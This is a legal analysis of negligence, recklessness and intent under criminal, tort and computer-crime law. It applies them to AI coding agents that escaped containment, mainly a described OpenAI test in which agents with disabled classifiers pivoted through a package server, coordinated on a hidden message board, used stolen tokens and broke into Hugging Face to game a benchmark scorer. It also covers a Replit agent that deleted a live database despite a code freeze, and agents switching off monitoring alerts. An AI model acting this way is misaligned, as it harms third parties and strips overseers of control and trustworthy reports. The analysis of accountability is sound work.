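# Negligence and intent in assigning responsibility for harm done by code-generating AI systems that were not adequately contained

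## The levels of fault in criminal and civil law

Code-generating AI systems write computer code and, when a company gives them the tools, also run it. Suppose a company is testing such a system, or has just released it, and the system breaks into a stranger's computers and damages them without anyone at the company telling it to. Prosecutors and courts must decide whether the company, or anyone who works there, is legally responsible. Their decision depends largely on fault, meaning what the people concerned wanted, knew or should have noticed. Criminal law usually requires a higher level of fault than civil law does.

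van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagined a version of this case. Researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and the worm slips out of the test environment and damages property around the world. Two years later OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described a real intrusion, in which models under test got into the systems of another company through "dangerous actions that no human directed".

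An AI agent is a model set to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or the internet. In its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of an agent that is told to plan a holiday, then picks the destination and books the flights itself. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to stop whatever runs inside it from reaching other systems. Containment covers the sandbox and everything else that keeps an agent within set limits: network isolation, restricted passwords and access keys, monitoring, and a way to shut the agent down.

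Safeguards are separate from containment. They are the training, filters and classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests or outputs) that make a model refuse harmful actions or that block them. A company may weaken safeguards on purpose to measure what a model can do at its most dangerous, and preventing harm then depends mostly on containment. The developer is whoever builds the model, and the operator is whoever runs it for a task. In an internal test, one company is usually both.

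### Criminal and civil cases

A prosecutor brings a criminal case on behalf of the state, and a conviction can lead to a fine or prison. The injured party brings a civil case, usually to seek damages, money to compensate for the loss. A company cannot go to prison, though its employees can.

Criminal and civil cases also differ in how much proof they need. In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a New York judge's finding that a 12-year-old boy had committed an act that would have been larceny in an adult. The judge had relied on a preponderance of the evidence, the usual civil standard, which means that a fact is more likely true than not. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt in criminal trials, and it extended that protection to children accused of crimes. In its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court reasoned that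 a conviction could take away the accused's liberty and would certainly damage his good name. English courts make the same distinction and call the civil standard "the balance of probabilities."

The same evidence can be enough to win a civil case but not a criminal one. Suppose the only disputed point is whether an engineer read a warning before restarting a test, and the evidence makes it about 70 per cent likely that she did. That would prove the point for a civil claimant but not for a prosecutor.

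A conviction also expresses moral blame, which an award of damages does not. Damages move a loss from the person who suffered it to the person who should bear it, and a company can pay them without anyone thinking it wicked. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, criminal law deals with conduct that society regards as morally blameworthy, and society mostly reserves punishment for people who acted deliberately. A crime therefore normally requires both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind (mens rea). According to the guide, developers of generative AI probably face a low criminal risk at present.

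### Four levels of criminal fault

The standard American account of mens rea comes from section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed in 1962. The Code is a model for legislatures and is not itself law. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Code's drafters wanted legislatures to use only four terms in place of old words with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously" and "wickedly". Some states adopted the four terms almost unchanged. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* lists all four, and the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* differs mainly in using "intentionally" instead of "purposely". Congress never adopted the Code, so the mental state required for a federal crime depends on the wording of the statute that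 defines it.

The four terms are easiest to follow in a case that doesn't involve computers. A man burns a pile of brush in his yard, and the fire spreads and destroys his neighbour's shed.

He acts *purposely* if it is his conscious object to burn the shed, and the brush is only his excuse for lighting a fire.

He acts *knowingly* if he only wants to get rid of the brush, but has heaped it against the shed wall and is aware that the shed is practically certain to burn. For an existing fact, rather than a future result, the Code accepts the slightly lower standard of being aware of a high probability that the fact is true, unless he actually believes that it is not. So a man who strongly suspects that the shed belongs to his neighbour, and does not actually believe otherwise, legally knows that it does.

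He acts *recklessly* if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. For example, on a dry, windy day, he watches sparks blow over the fence, thinks about the shed, and carries on. Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation.

He acts *negligently*, in the criminal sense, if he should be aware of a risk of that kind but is not. Suppose the wind and the sparks are the same, but he goes indoors without ever thinking of the shed. His failure to perceive the risk must be a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take.

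The last two versions of the man may do exactly the same things in the yard and differ only in whether he noticed the risk. Similarly, if somebody at an AI company read an alert, or a manager discussed the danger in a message, that can turn criminal negligence into recklessness even though the sandbox was built no worse. The risk must also be "unjustifiable", and the Code tells courts to consider the nature and purpose of the conduct. A company that runs a dangerous test to learn how to protect the public has a better argument than one that skipped a containment check to save a week, although a good purpose does not excuse leaving out an easy precaution.

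Lawyers often use "intent" to cover both purpose and knowledge. That wider sense is more useful in AI cases, because hardly anyone suspects a developer of wanting the damage. The Code uses a narrower sense, equating "intentionally" with "purposely".

Section 2.02 also provides that proof of a higher level of fault satisfies a lower one, so a prosecutor who needs only negligence can succeed by proving recklessness. Where a statute does not specify a level of fault, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. Under the Code, criminal negligence is therefore enough only where the legislature has specified it, which it has done for only some crimes.

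Poor containment often consists of omissions, such as failing to cut the internet connection or check the logs. Section 2.01 of the Code allows a conviction for an omission alone only if the definition of the crime covers it or another law imposed a duty to act. A prosecutor can often get around this limit by pointing to something the company did, such as starting the agent or restarting it after an alarm.

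### Ordinary negligence and strict liability

Civil courts mostly apply a lower standard. Under California's general rule, as described in an analysis by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, people are responsible for injuries caused by a "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves. A gross deviation is not necessary. Suppose the man with the brush pile chose a still day, cleared a strip of bare earth and had a hose ready, but then went inside for ten minutes to answer the telephone, and an ember drifted. A court could well find that a reasonable person would have stayed outside. He would then have to pay for his neighbour's shed, though he would be very unlikely to face prosecution.

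Under strict liability, even perfect care is no defence. Suppose a man burning brush stays by the fire with a hose in his hand, but a freak gust carries the fire over his neighbour's fence. The neighbour would bear the loss under a negligence rule, whereas strict liability would make the man pay. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is in the community. Burning a little brush probably would not qualify. Developing the most capable AI systems might, but the question is open, and courts are slow to add activities to the list.

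Criminal law also imposes strict liability, but only narrowly. The *Model Penal Code* limits it to minor infractions, which it calls violations, and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended to impose liability without fault.

### What a negligence claim must prove

A claimant who sues in negligence has to establish all four elements that VCU Libraries' *Negligence Torts* sets out for students: duty, breach, causation and damage. The escaped worm illustrates each one.

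*Duty* means that the company owed the claimant reasonable care. This is rarely hard to show when property is damaged, because American law imposes the duty towards everyone an activity foreseeably puts at risk, even those who have no contract with the company. *Breach* means that the company fell short of that care, for instance by running the test on a machine connected to the internet. Courts treat a departure from industry safety practice as strong evidence of breach, and often treat violating a safety statute as even stronger evidence.

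*Causation* requires that the damage would not have happened but for the breach, and that it was a reasonably foreseeable kind of consequence. The Law Commission expects problems with both requirements when the cause is an AI system, since nobody may be able to explain why the system acted as it did, and a defendant may argue that its behaviour was unforeseeable. *Damage* means actual loss. If the worm escapes but dies out harmlessly, the company may have been very careless and still owe nothing in negligence.

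A negligence claim also fails if the company took every reasonable precaution and the agent got out anyway, because the company breached no duty. The victim then goes without compensation unless some form of strict liability applies.

### Why the AI system is not the defendant

Only a legal person can be sued or prosecuted, and the Law Commission states that AI systems are not legal persons. An AI agent can therefore no more be sued or prosecuted than a fire can, even though it chooses its own steps towards a goal, may leave a written record of its reasoning, and people readily describe it as having "gone rogue". Lavy, Munden and colleagues start from the same premise in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement prepared for an expert group called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*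 (2026), they conclude that responsibility must therefore fall on the people and companies who develop, deploy and use the system.

Like an AI system, a company is not a human being, but the law has made it a legal person. It owns property from which it can pay for harm, and the Model Penal Code's definition of a "person" includes corporations where relevant. Several American states have acted to stop AI systems from gaining the same status. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* adds Tennessee. One worry behind such bills is that companies would otherwise blame their software for accidents.

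The state of mind that counts is always a human one, or one that the law attributes to a company through its people. In Britain, for example, it is a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement to draw someone into certain investments. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write to investors. The system learns that false claims sell better, and no employee reads the letters. Because what the system "knew" is irrelevant, a prosecutor would have to show that the company knew of the falsehoods, which is difficult when nobody looked, or that it was aware of the risk and unreasonably took it. If the prosecutor can show neither, there is no crime, although the investors were deceived. The Commission calls such outcomes "liability gaps", but it also points out that nobody is legally responsible for plenty of harm that doesn't involve AI.

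Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of rogue agents hides managers' decisions, and that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour risk building the company's defence for it. This seems right as advice on where to look, but it does not establish fault. Every action of an agent can be traced to some human decision, and that decision may have been reasonable at the time.

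The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still contest causation and foreseeability, and may still argue that others were at fault. Defendants will presumably recast much of the barred argument as a claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

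### The order of the questions

A prosecutor or claimant must first establish what the agent did and what people at the developer knew at each stage. The prosecutor must then show that this knowledge amounts to intent under the computer-crime laws, or else find a crime that requires a lower level of fault. For a crime of recklessness, the prosecutor must show that somebody consciously disregarded the risk, and for a crime of negligence, that the failure to perceive it was a gross lapse. Courts have few AI cases to guide them and are likely to reason from older ones, such as those involving a carelessly handled gun or a failed safety measure. They must also decide whether a reasonable developer would have anticipated this kind of harm. A civil claimant has to choose between negligence, nuisance and product liability. Both criminal and civil cases need a defendant, who may be the developer,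 the operator or an individual employee. If none of them fits, the remaining question is whether legislatures should create new offences.

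## Establishing what happened and what the developer knew

To judge fault, an investigator has to find out who at the AI developer learned what, and when. Much of that record is already public for the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises. KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company's servers.

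OpenAI's account comes mostly from the technical report it published on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found during six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research non-profit, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information.

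Wijk and colleagues read the agents' messages and reasoning. They did not examine how OpenAI's staff had responded or check the claims in OpenAI's report. Their work is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did, but hardly any evidence of what people at OpenAI knew. The main public source on what they knew is OpenAI itself, whose fault is in question and which had outside lawyers helping with its response. A claimant could use OpenAI's admissions against it, but a court would probably treat its explanations with more caution.

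### The test and its containment

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software, then retrieve hidden data, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded. OpenAI ran the test to measure the most its models could do and to decide what safeguards they would need before release, so it switched off the classifiers that normally stop them from doing high-risk hacking.

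Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to customers with safeguards in place. The other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running on the research model did most of the damage.

With the classifiers off, protecting outsiders depended on isolation. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. But the agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal package server running Artifactory, a third-party product. That server could reach the internet, and many of the agents shared a single login to it. The agents' whole task was to find weaknesses in software, and the server gave them a possible way around the network controls.

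The purpose of the test counts in OpenAI's favour, but it justifies giving up only those precautions that would have spoiled the measurement. Leaving the classifiers on would have spoiled it, but other protections might not have. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and tool set-up it uses in its products could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task. It also tested an automatic reviewer that it offers to customers, a second model that checks risky actions before they run. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs that OpenAI examined. Because these experiments came later, they do not prove that OpenAI knew in July how well such measures would work, but they do suggest that it had a workable precaution available.

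### The warning signs from May to July

The trouble began in training, two months before the intrusion. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it could not reach, a task OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. The agent tried and failed to force the package server to connect to the internet for it. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, gradually turning the server into a message board.

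By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the package server. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of internet access that the rules did not allow.

Also on 26 May, agents in separate research, using a web connection that OpenAI provided, found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They used the tokens to create material on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion, and does not list it among what its staff noticed in May. Still, its agents had used strangers' credentials on the same platform that they broke into six weeks later. An email showing that an employee had noticed the token use would greatly strengthen a case against the company.

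The signs were clearer a month later. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator control of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who responded traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

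The agents' activity continued for another week, until it knocked the server out late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then rebuilt the server, removed the shared login and blocked the routes it knew about. On 6 July it reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, and on 7 July it restarted its cyber tests.

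OpenAI says that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board and did not see the significance of the agents' communication. Yet its on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. The most likely explanation is that each group had some of the information and nobody combined it. This matters to a prosecutor trying to prove recklessness, because the person who decided to restart the tests may have known less than the engineers on call in June. OpenAI has since said that it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

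OpenAI's best defence of the restart is that it had repaired the server and that the agents escaped in July through a different, previously unknown flaw. This is a fair point about that flaw, but it is less persuasive as a defence of continuing to rely on the same server, since the agents had found another unknown flaw in it only days before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the technical report as showing that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes only that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

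OpenAI discovered some of the most telling facts only afterwards. When it reviewed its training records, it found that one training run behind the research model had increasingly rewarded cheating and probing of the surrounding systems. It also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. These findings help to explain why the agents looked for another way to pass. They are little evidence of what anyone knew on 7 July, although a claimant could argue that a careful company would have looked sooner.

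### The intrusion

The repairs held for less than two days. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC) and set up a new message board that afternoon. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. These figures are approximate because a small part of the activity was missing from the data, and because there was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

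Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own side, and Schneier (2026) quotes its timeline in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents first took over a computing environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. On 10 July they found 14 login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed online. They entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

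By then the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, collected credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's summary sounds milder because it concentrates on customers, and the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seem to relate to hacking benchmarks. The two descriptions are compatible, but they lead to different estimates of the harm. The agents had very wide access but appear to have done little lasting damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models or datasets. The company did have to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, and those costs are the most obvious loss for a civil claim.

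Investigators disagree about why the agents wanted to get into Hugging Face. Hugging Face inferred that they meant to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but in their messages they planned around a check on whether a flag had been obtained properly. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results. On either account the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and nobody has produced evidence that a person at OpenAI wanted them inside Hugging Face.

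The agents also left written records of their actions and reasoning. One agent, already able to run code on several Hugging Face servers, asked the others to wait while it prepared to copy out a dataset. Another, reasoning about whether the attack was within scope, generated "This is arguably unauthorized". Such text can be evidence about precautions, though it cannot establish a guilty mind. A person or program reading it as it was generated would have had grounds to stop the run, and OpenAI has since put much more computing power into this kind of monitoring.

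### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI tools to sort through its security data. When it disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, it had already informed law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, got in touch on 17 July to ask whether its own data had been affected.

OpenAI received its first useful alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The alert concerned unusual use of credentials for the package server. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. The agents had meanwhile begun attacking OpenAI's own network, and they gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced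 some of these credentials after the break-in, and OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration.

California says OpenAI discovered its loss of control only because Hugging Face told it about the attack. That is too simple according to OpenAI's dates, because its own alert started the internal investigation. But the alert did not reveal any link with Hugging Face, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to confirm one. Neither side disputes that hundreds of agents attacked another company for days without OpenAI noticing at the time, and this matters more for a negligence case than how OpenAI found out.

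### What California alleges

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. No court has yet ruled on his factual claims. He makes them "on information and belief", the usual phrase for claims that a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He claims that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He also accuses the company of breaking its internal safety policies and putting growth ahead of caution. He describes further attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on databases of widely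 used code and on foreign government databases that hold health information.

Bonta's most quoted allegation is that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If many of those episodes came before July and senior people heard about them, it would be very hard for OpenAI to argue that it was unaware of the risk. The number alone doesn't show how many episodes came before July, how serious they were, or whether "lost control" covers anything from a blocked connection to a break-in. Bonta complains that OpenAI has refused to give him details of all the incidents. He says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

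OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards as proof of an "extensive and transparent effort" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This claim about the industry could hurt OpenAI as much as help it, because it makes OpenAI look less unusual but also implies that developers in general knew agents might do this.

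Boone also reports that Bonta referred to an early October announcement in which OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. That discovery is not evidence of what OpenAI knew in July, but it would count heavily if a similar escape happened now, because each disclosed incident adds to what a developer can be expected to anticipate.

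Other states had begun asking questions much earlier. In a letter of 4 August on behalf of 15 states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) challenged OpenAI's description of its test environment as isolated. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* quotes her complaint that OpenAI had failed to confirm the isolation before relying on it. The instruction to preserve records may be the most useful part of the letter, because alert logs and staff messages would show whether anyone understood the danger, which published reports can only suggest.

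### Escapes at other companies

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed intrusions by their own models, and Defense One (2026) groups Anthropic's with OpenAI's as the "July breakouts". Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations from environments that were wrongly connected to the internet, so they may have met no barrier at all, whereas OpenAI's got past a barrier through a previously unknown flaw. A claimant would usually find the open connection easier to present as carelessness, because a routine check before the test could reveal it but could not reveal an unknown flaw. OpenAI's position is weaker than that comparison suggests, because by July its staff had already watched agents defeat the same server.

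### Testing, release and misuse

The experimental model in OpenAI's test was a research model that the company was running internally and had no plans to release. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale at the time, but the agents in the test ran without the safeguards that customers' versions had. Public discussion nevertheless often treats these escapes as if the companies had put a defective product on the market. For example, the Pennsylvania Attorney General, in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, accused OpenAI of having "released" an experimental model in July.

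When an AI system escapes from an internal test, the developer is also the operator. It chooses the task, the safeguards and the network connections, and it can stop the run. The victim is usually a stranger who never agreed to any risk. No customer gave a bad instruction, so the developer can blame nobody outside the company except perhaps the supplier of a faulty component.

A released product that does damage on its own involves at least one more party, the customer, who decides what the agent may access and may have accepted terms that limit the developer's liability. In the best-known example, from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on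 more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent's replies led him to think the data was permanently lost, but he was able to restore it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones, so that an agent could not wipe live data while working on an application. Lemkin's freeze had been only an instruction, which the agent could disregard. Separating the databases would have limited the damage whatever the agent did. A claimant in such a case would ask why Replit had not separated them earlier, and Replit might reply that Lemkin had chosen to let an experimental tool work on live data.

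Misuse by a criminal is different because a person intends the harm. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In such a case, the person giving the instructions is the obvious defendant. Any claim against the developer has to concern its safeguards against misuse, such as how well it screened requests and how quickly it closed the account, rather than how well it contained its own tests.

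The categories can overlap, as when a customer runs a released agent in a badly built sandbox or a criminal takes over an agent during a test. But evidence from one situation does not apply directly to another. OpenAI's finding that its product safeguards would have flagged the Hugging Face attack may reassure its customers, but it could count against OpenAI in a case about a test that ran without those safeguards.

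### The best-documented incidents compared

| Incident | What people knew beforehand | Precaution | How it failed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet during training, May 2026 | An agent had tried on 8 May; OpenAI does not report that staff noticed then | No direct internet access; packages came through an internal server | Agents made the server connect for them | No reported damage to outsiders through this route |
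| OpenAI agents take over the package server, 26 June to 5 July 2026 | A team had seen the message board and forbidden internet access in May | Limited login; security monitoring | Agents gained administrator rights, and staff let the run continue after an alert | Server outage inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 9 to 13 July 2026 | Responders knew that agents had taken over the server; leaders reportedly did not know of the message board | Rebuilt server with the known routes blocked | Agents found another unknown flaw, and OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July | Stolen credentials and private code, access to five customer datasets, clean-up costs |
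| OpenAI agents attack OpenAI's research systems, July 2026 | Hugging Face had announced its intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI had not connected it with its own tests | Monitoring of credential use | The alert came on the day agents gained administrator access to a cluster | Exposure of internal credentials; OpenAI reports no effect on customer data |
| Replit agent deletes a customer's database, July 2025 | Lemkin had seen the agent ignore instructions | A code freeze that relied on the agent's compliance | The agent could still change the live database | Temporary loss of business records |

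## Testing for intent under computer-crime laws

The main US federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. An OpenAI engineer who did by hand what the agents did to Hugging Face, using other people's credentials to enter live systems and copy private code, would almost certainly face charges under the Act. But the agents acted without anyone's instructions, so a prosecutor has to show that someone who built or ran the test had the required state of mind.

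### What the CFAA requires

The Act protects practically any computer connected to the internet, including many outside the United States. It defines a "person" to include companies, so OpenAI itself could be a defendant. The table lists the most relevant offences, based on the text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on 11 November 2026, has the same wording for clause (a)(5).

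| Clause | What the defendant must do | Fault required for the damage | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information | No damage necessary | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases, such as hacking for commercial gain |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmit a program, code or command | Intent to cause damage | 10 years if a listed harm follows, otherwise 1; more if someone is seriously hurt or dies |
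| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Recklessness | 5 years if a listed harm follows, otherwise 1 |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | None, but there must be both damage and loss | 1 year |

The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 in a year, physical injury, and damage to ten or more computers.

Suppose a student guesses a password, gets into a hospital's network and runs a scanning tool that crashes the appointments system. If she wanted the crash, she is guilty under (A). If she realised the tool might cause it and ran it anyway, she is guilty under (B). If the danger never occurred to her, she is still guilty under (C). Now suppose she means to scan her own computer but mistypes the address, and the tool gets into the hospital's network and crashes the same system. Neither (B) nor (C) covers her, however careless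 she was, because she never intended to access that network.

Clauses (B) and (C) therefore lower the level of fault required for the damage, but not for the access. Clause (A) does not mention access, and a prosecutor might argue that a person who starts an agent knowingly transmits commands. But (A) requires intent to cause damage, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone at OpenAI had that intent.

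The prosecutor would also have to prove damage, which the Act defines as impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Copying private code does not obviously impair it. Running an intruder's code on 41 of Hugging Face's workers arguably does impair them, and if a court agreed, the 41 workers would exceed the ten-computer threshold. The cost of rebuilding machines and hiring specialists counts as loss. A prosecutor could avoid having to prove damage by charging under (a)(2)(C), which covers obtaining information, but would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

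### Whether disabling safeguards is enough

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, suggests that a prosecutor could use (B). It points out that OpenAI gave a highly capable model the task of exploiting software, deliberately disabled its safeguards and left it a restricted route to the internet. It says this "could constitute a reckless disregard of a known risk". *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, also thinks the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly.

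The evidence of recklessness is, if anything, stronger than Cohen and colleagues knew when they published on 3 August, because OpenAI's technical report later that month revealed that its staff had already dealt with agents taking over the package server. But under (B), recklessness applies only to the damage. The prosecutor must also prove that somebody intentionally accessed Hugging Face's computers without authorisation, and switching off a classifier is not accessing anyone's computer. Cohen and colleagues quote the access requirement but do not identify a person who met it. They cite two earlier cases for support, *United States v. Morris* and *Bowen v. Porsche*.

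They also advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, along with the risks considered and who approved it. They see this record as a defence against a charge of recklessness, but it could also help the prosecution by proving that the company was aware of the risks.

### The Morris worm

In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell, began writing a worm to demonstrate how poor security was on the early internet. *United States v. Morris* (1991), a ruling on his conviction by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, describes four ways the worm could enter a computer. It could exploit a bug in an email program, exploit another in a program that gave out information about users, use a feature that let people move between certain machines without a password, or guess passwords.

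Morris wanted the worm to spread widely, but not to do harm or attract attention. He designed it to check whether a machine already had a copy, because several copies would slow the machine down and eventually crash it. He worried that other programmers would block the worm by making their machines falsely answer "yes", so he programmed it to copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machines.

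On 2 November Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. Copies piled up and machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Morris and a friend at Harvard anonymously sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, the worm infected about 10 per cent of the machines on the internet.

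A jury convicted Morris under an earlier version of clause (a)(5). That version covered anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes damage or prevents their use, with losses of at least $1,000. On appeal, Morris argued that "intentionally" also applied to the damage, which he had never wanted.

The Second Circuit disagreed, concluding that prosecutors had to prove intent to access the computers but not intent to damage them. In the original 1984 Act, Congress had put a word specifying a mental state before both the access and the damage. When it rewrote the clause in 1986, it put one only before the access. The judges also relied on a Senate report explaining that Congress wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

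Morris also argued that he had only exceeded the access he already had, since he was allowed to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court rejected this too, because he had designed the worm to enter machines where he had no account, and it upheld his conviction. The trial court had sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service, a $10,050 fine and the cost of his supervision. Congress has since rewritten the clause again, and today's (C) is the closest to the offence Morris committed.

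Schneier, a security expert, asks why prosecutors aren't charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and how the Hugging Face attack differs from the Morris worm, which he calls another "experiment that escaped the lab". Morris deliberately released his worm on the internet and programmed it to enter computers he had no right to use. Only the rate at which it copied itself was an accident. OpenAI's staff put their agents in a sandbox, reportedly told them to stay there, and gave them software to attack inside the test. As far as anyone has shown, the agents' entry into other people's computers was an accident. The *Morris* ruling makes a hacker responsible for damage he didn't intend, but it doesn't make careless access a crime.

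The ruling does help prosecutors when a developer sends an agent to break into outside systems and lets it choose which ones. Morris did not choose the individual machines, and the worm entered them without further instructions from him. The developer therefore could not escape conviction just by pointing to the agent's autonomy.

### The Porsche software update

*Bowen v. Porsche* was a civil case. The CFAA lets victims sue anyone who violates it. They face a lighter burden of proof than prosecutors do, but they must prove the same intent. The Act also bars suits for the negligent design or manufacture of software, which suggests that Congress did not mean it to punish careless engineering.

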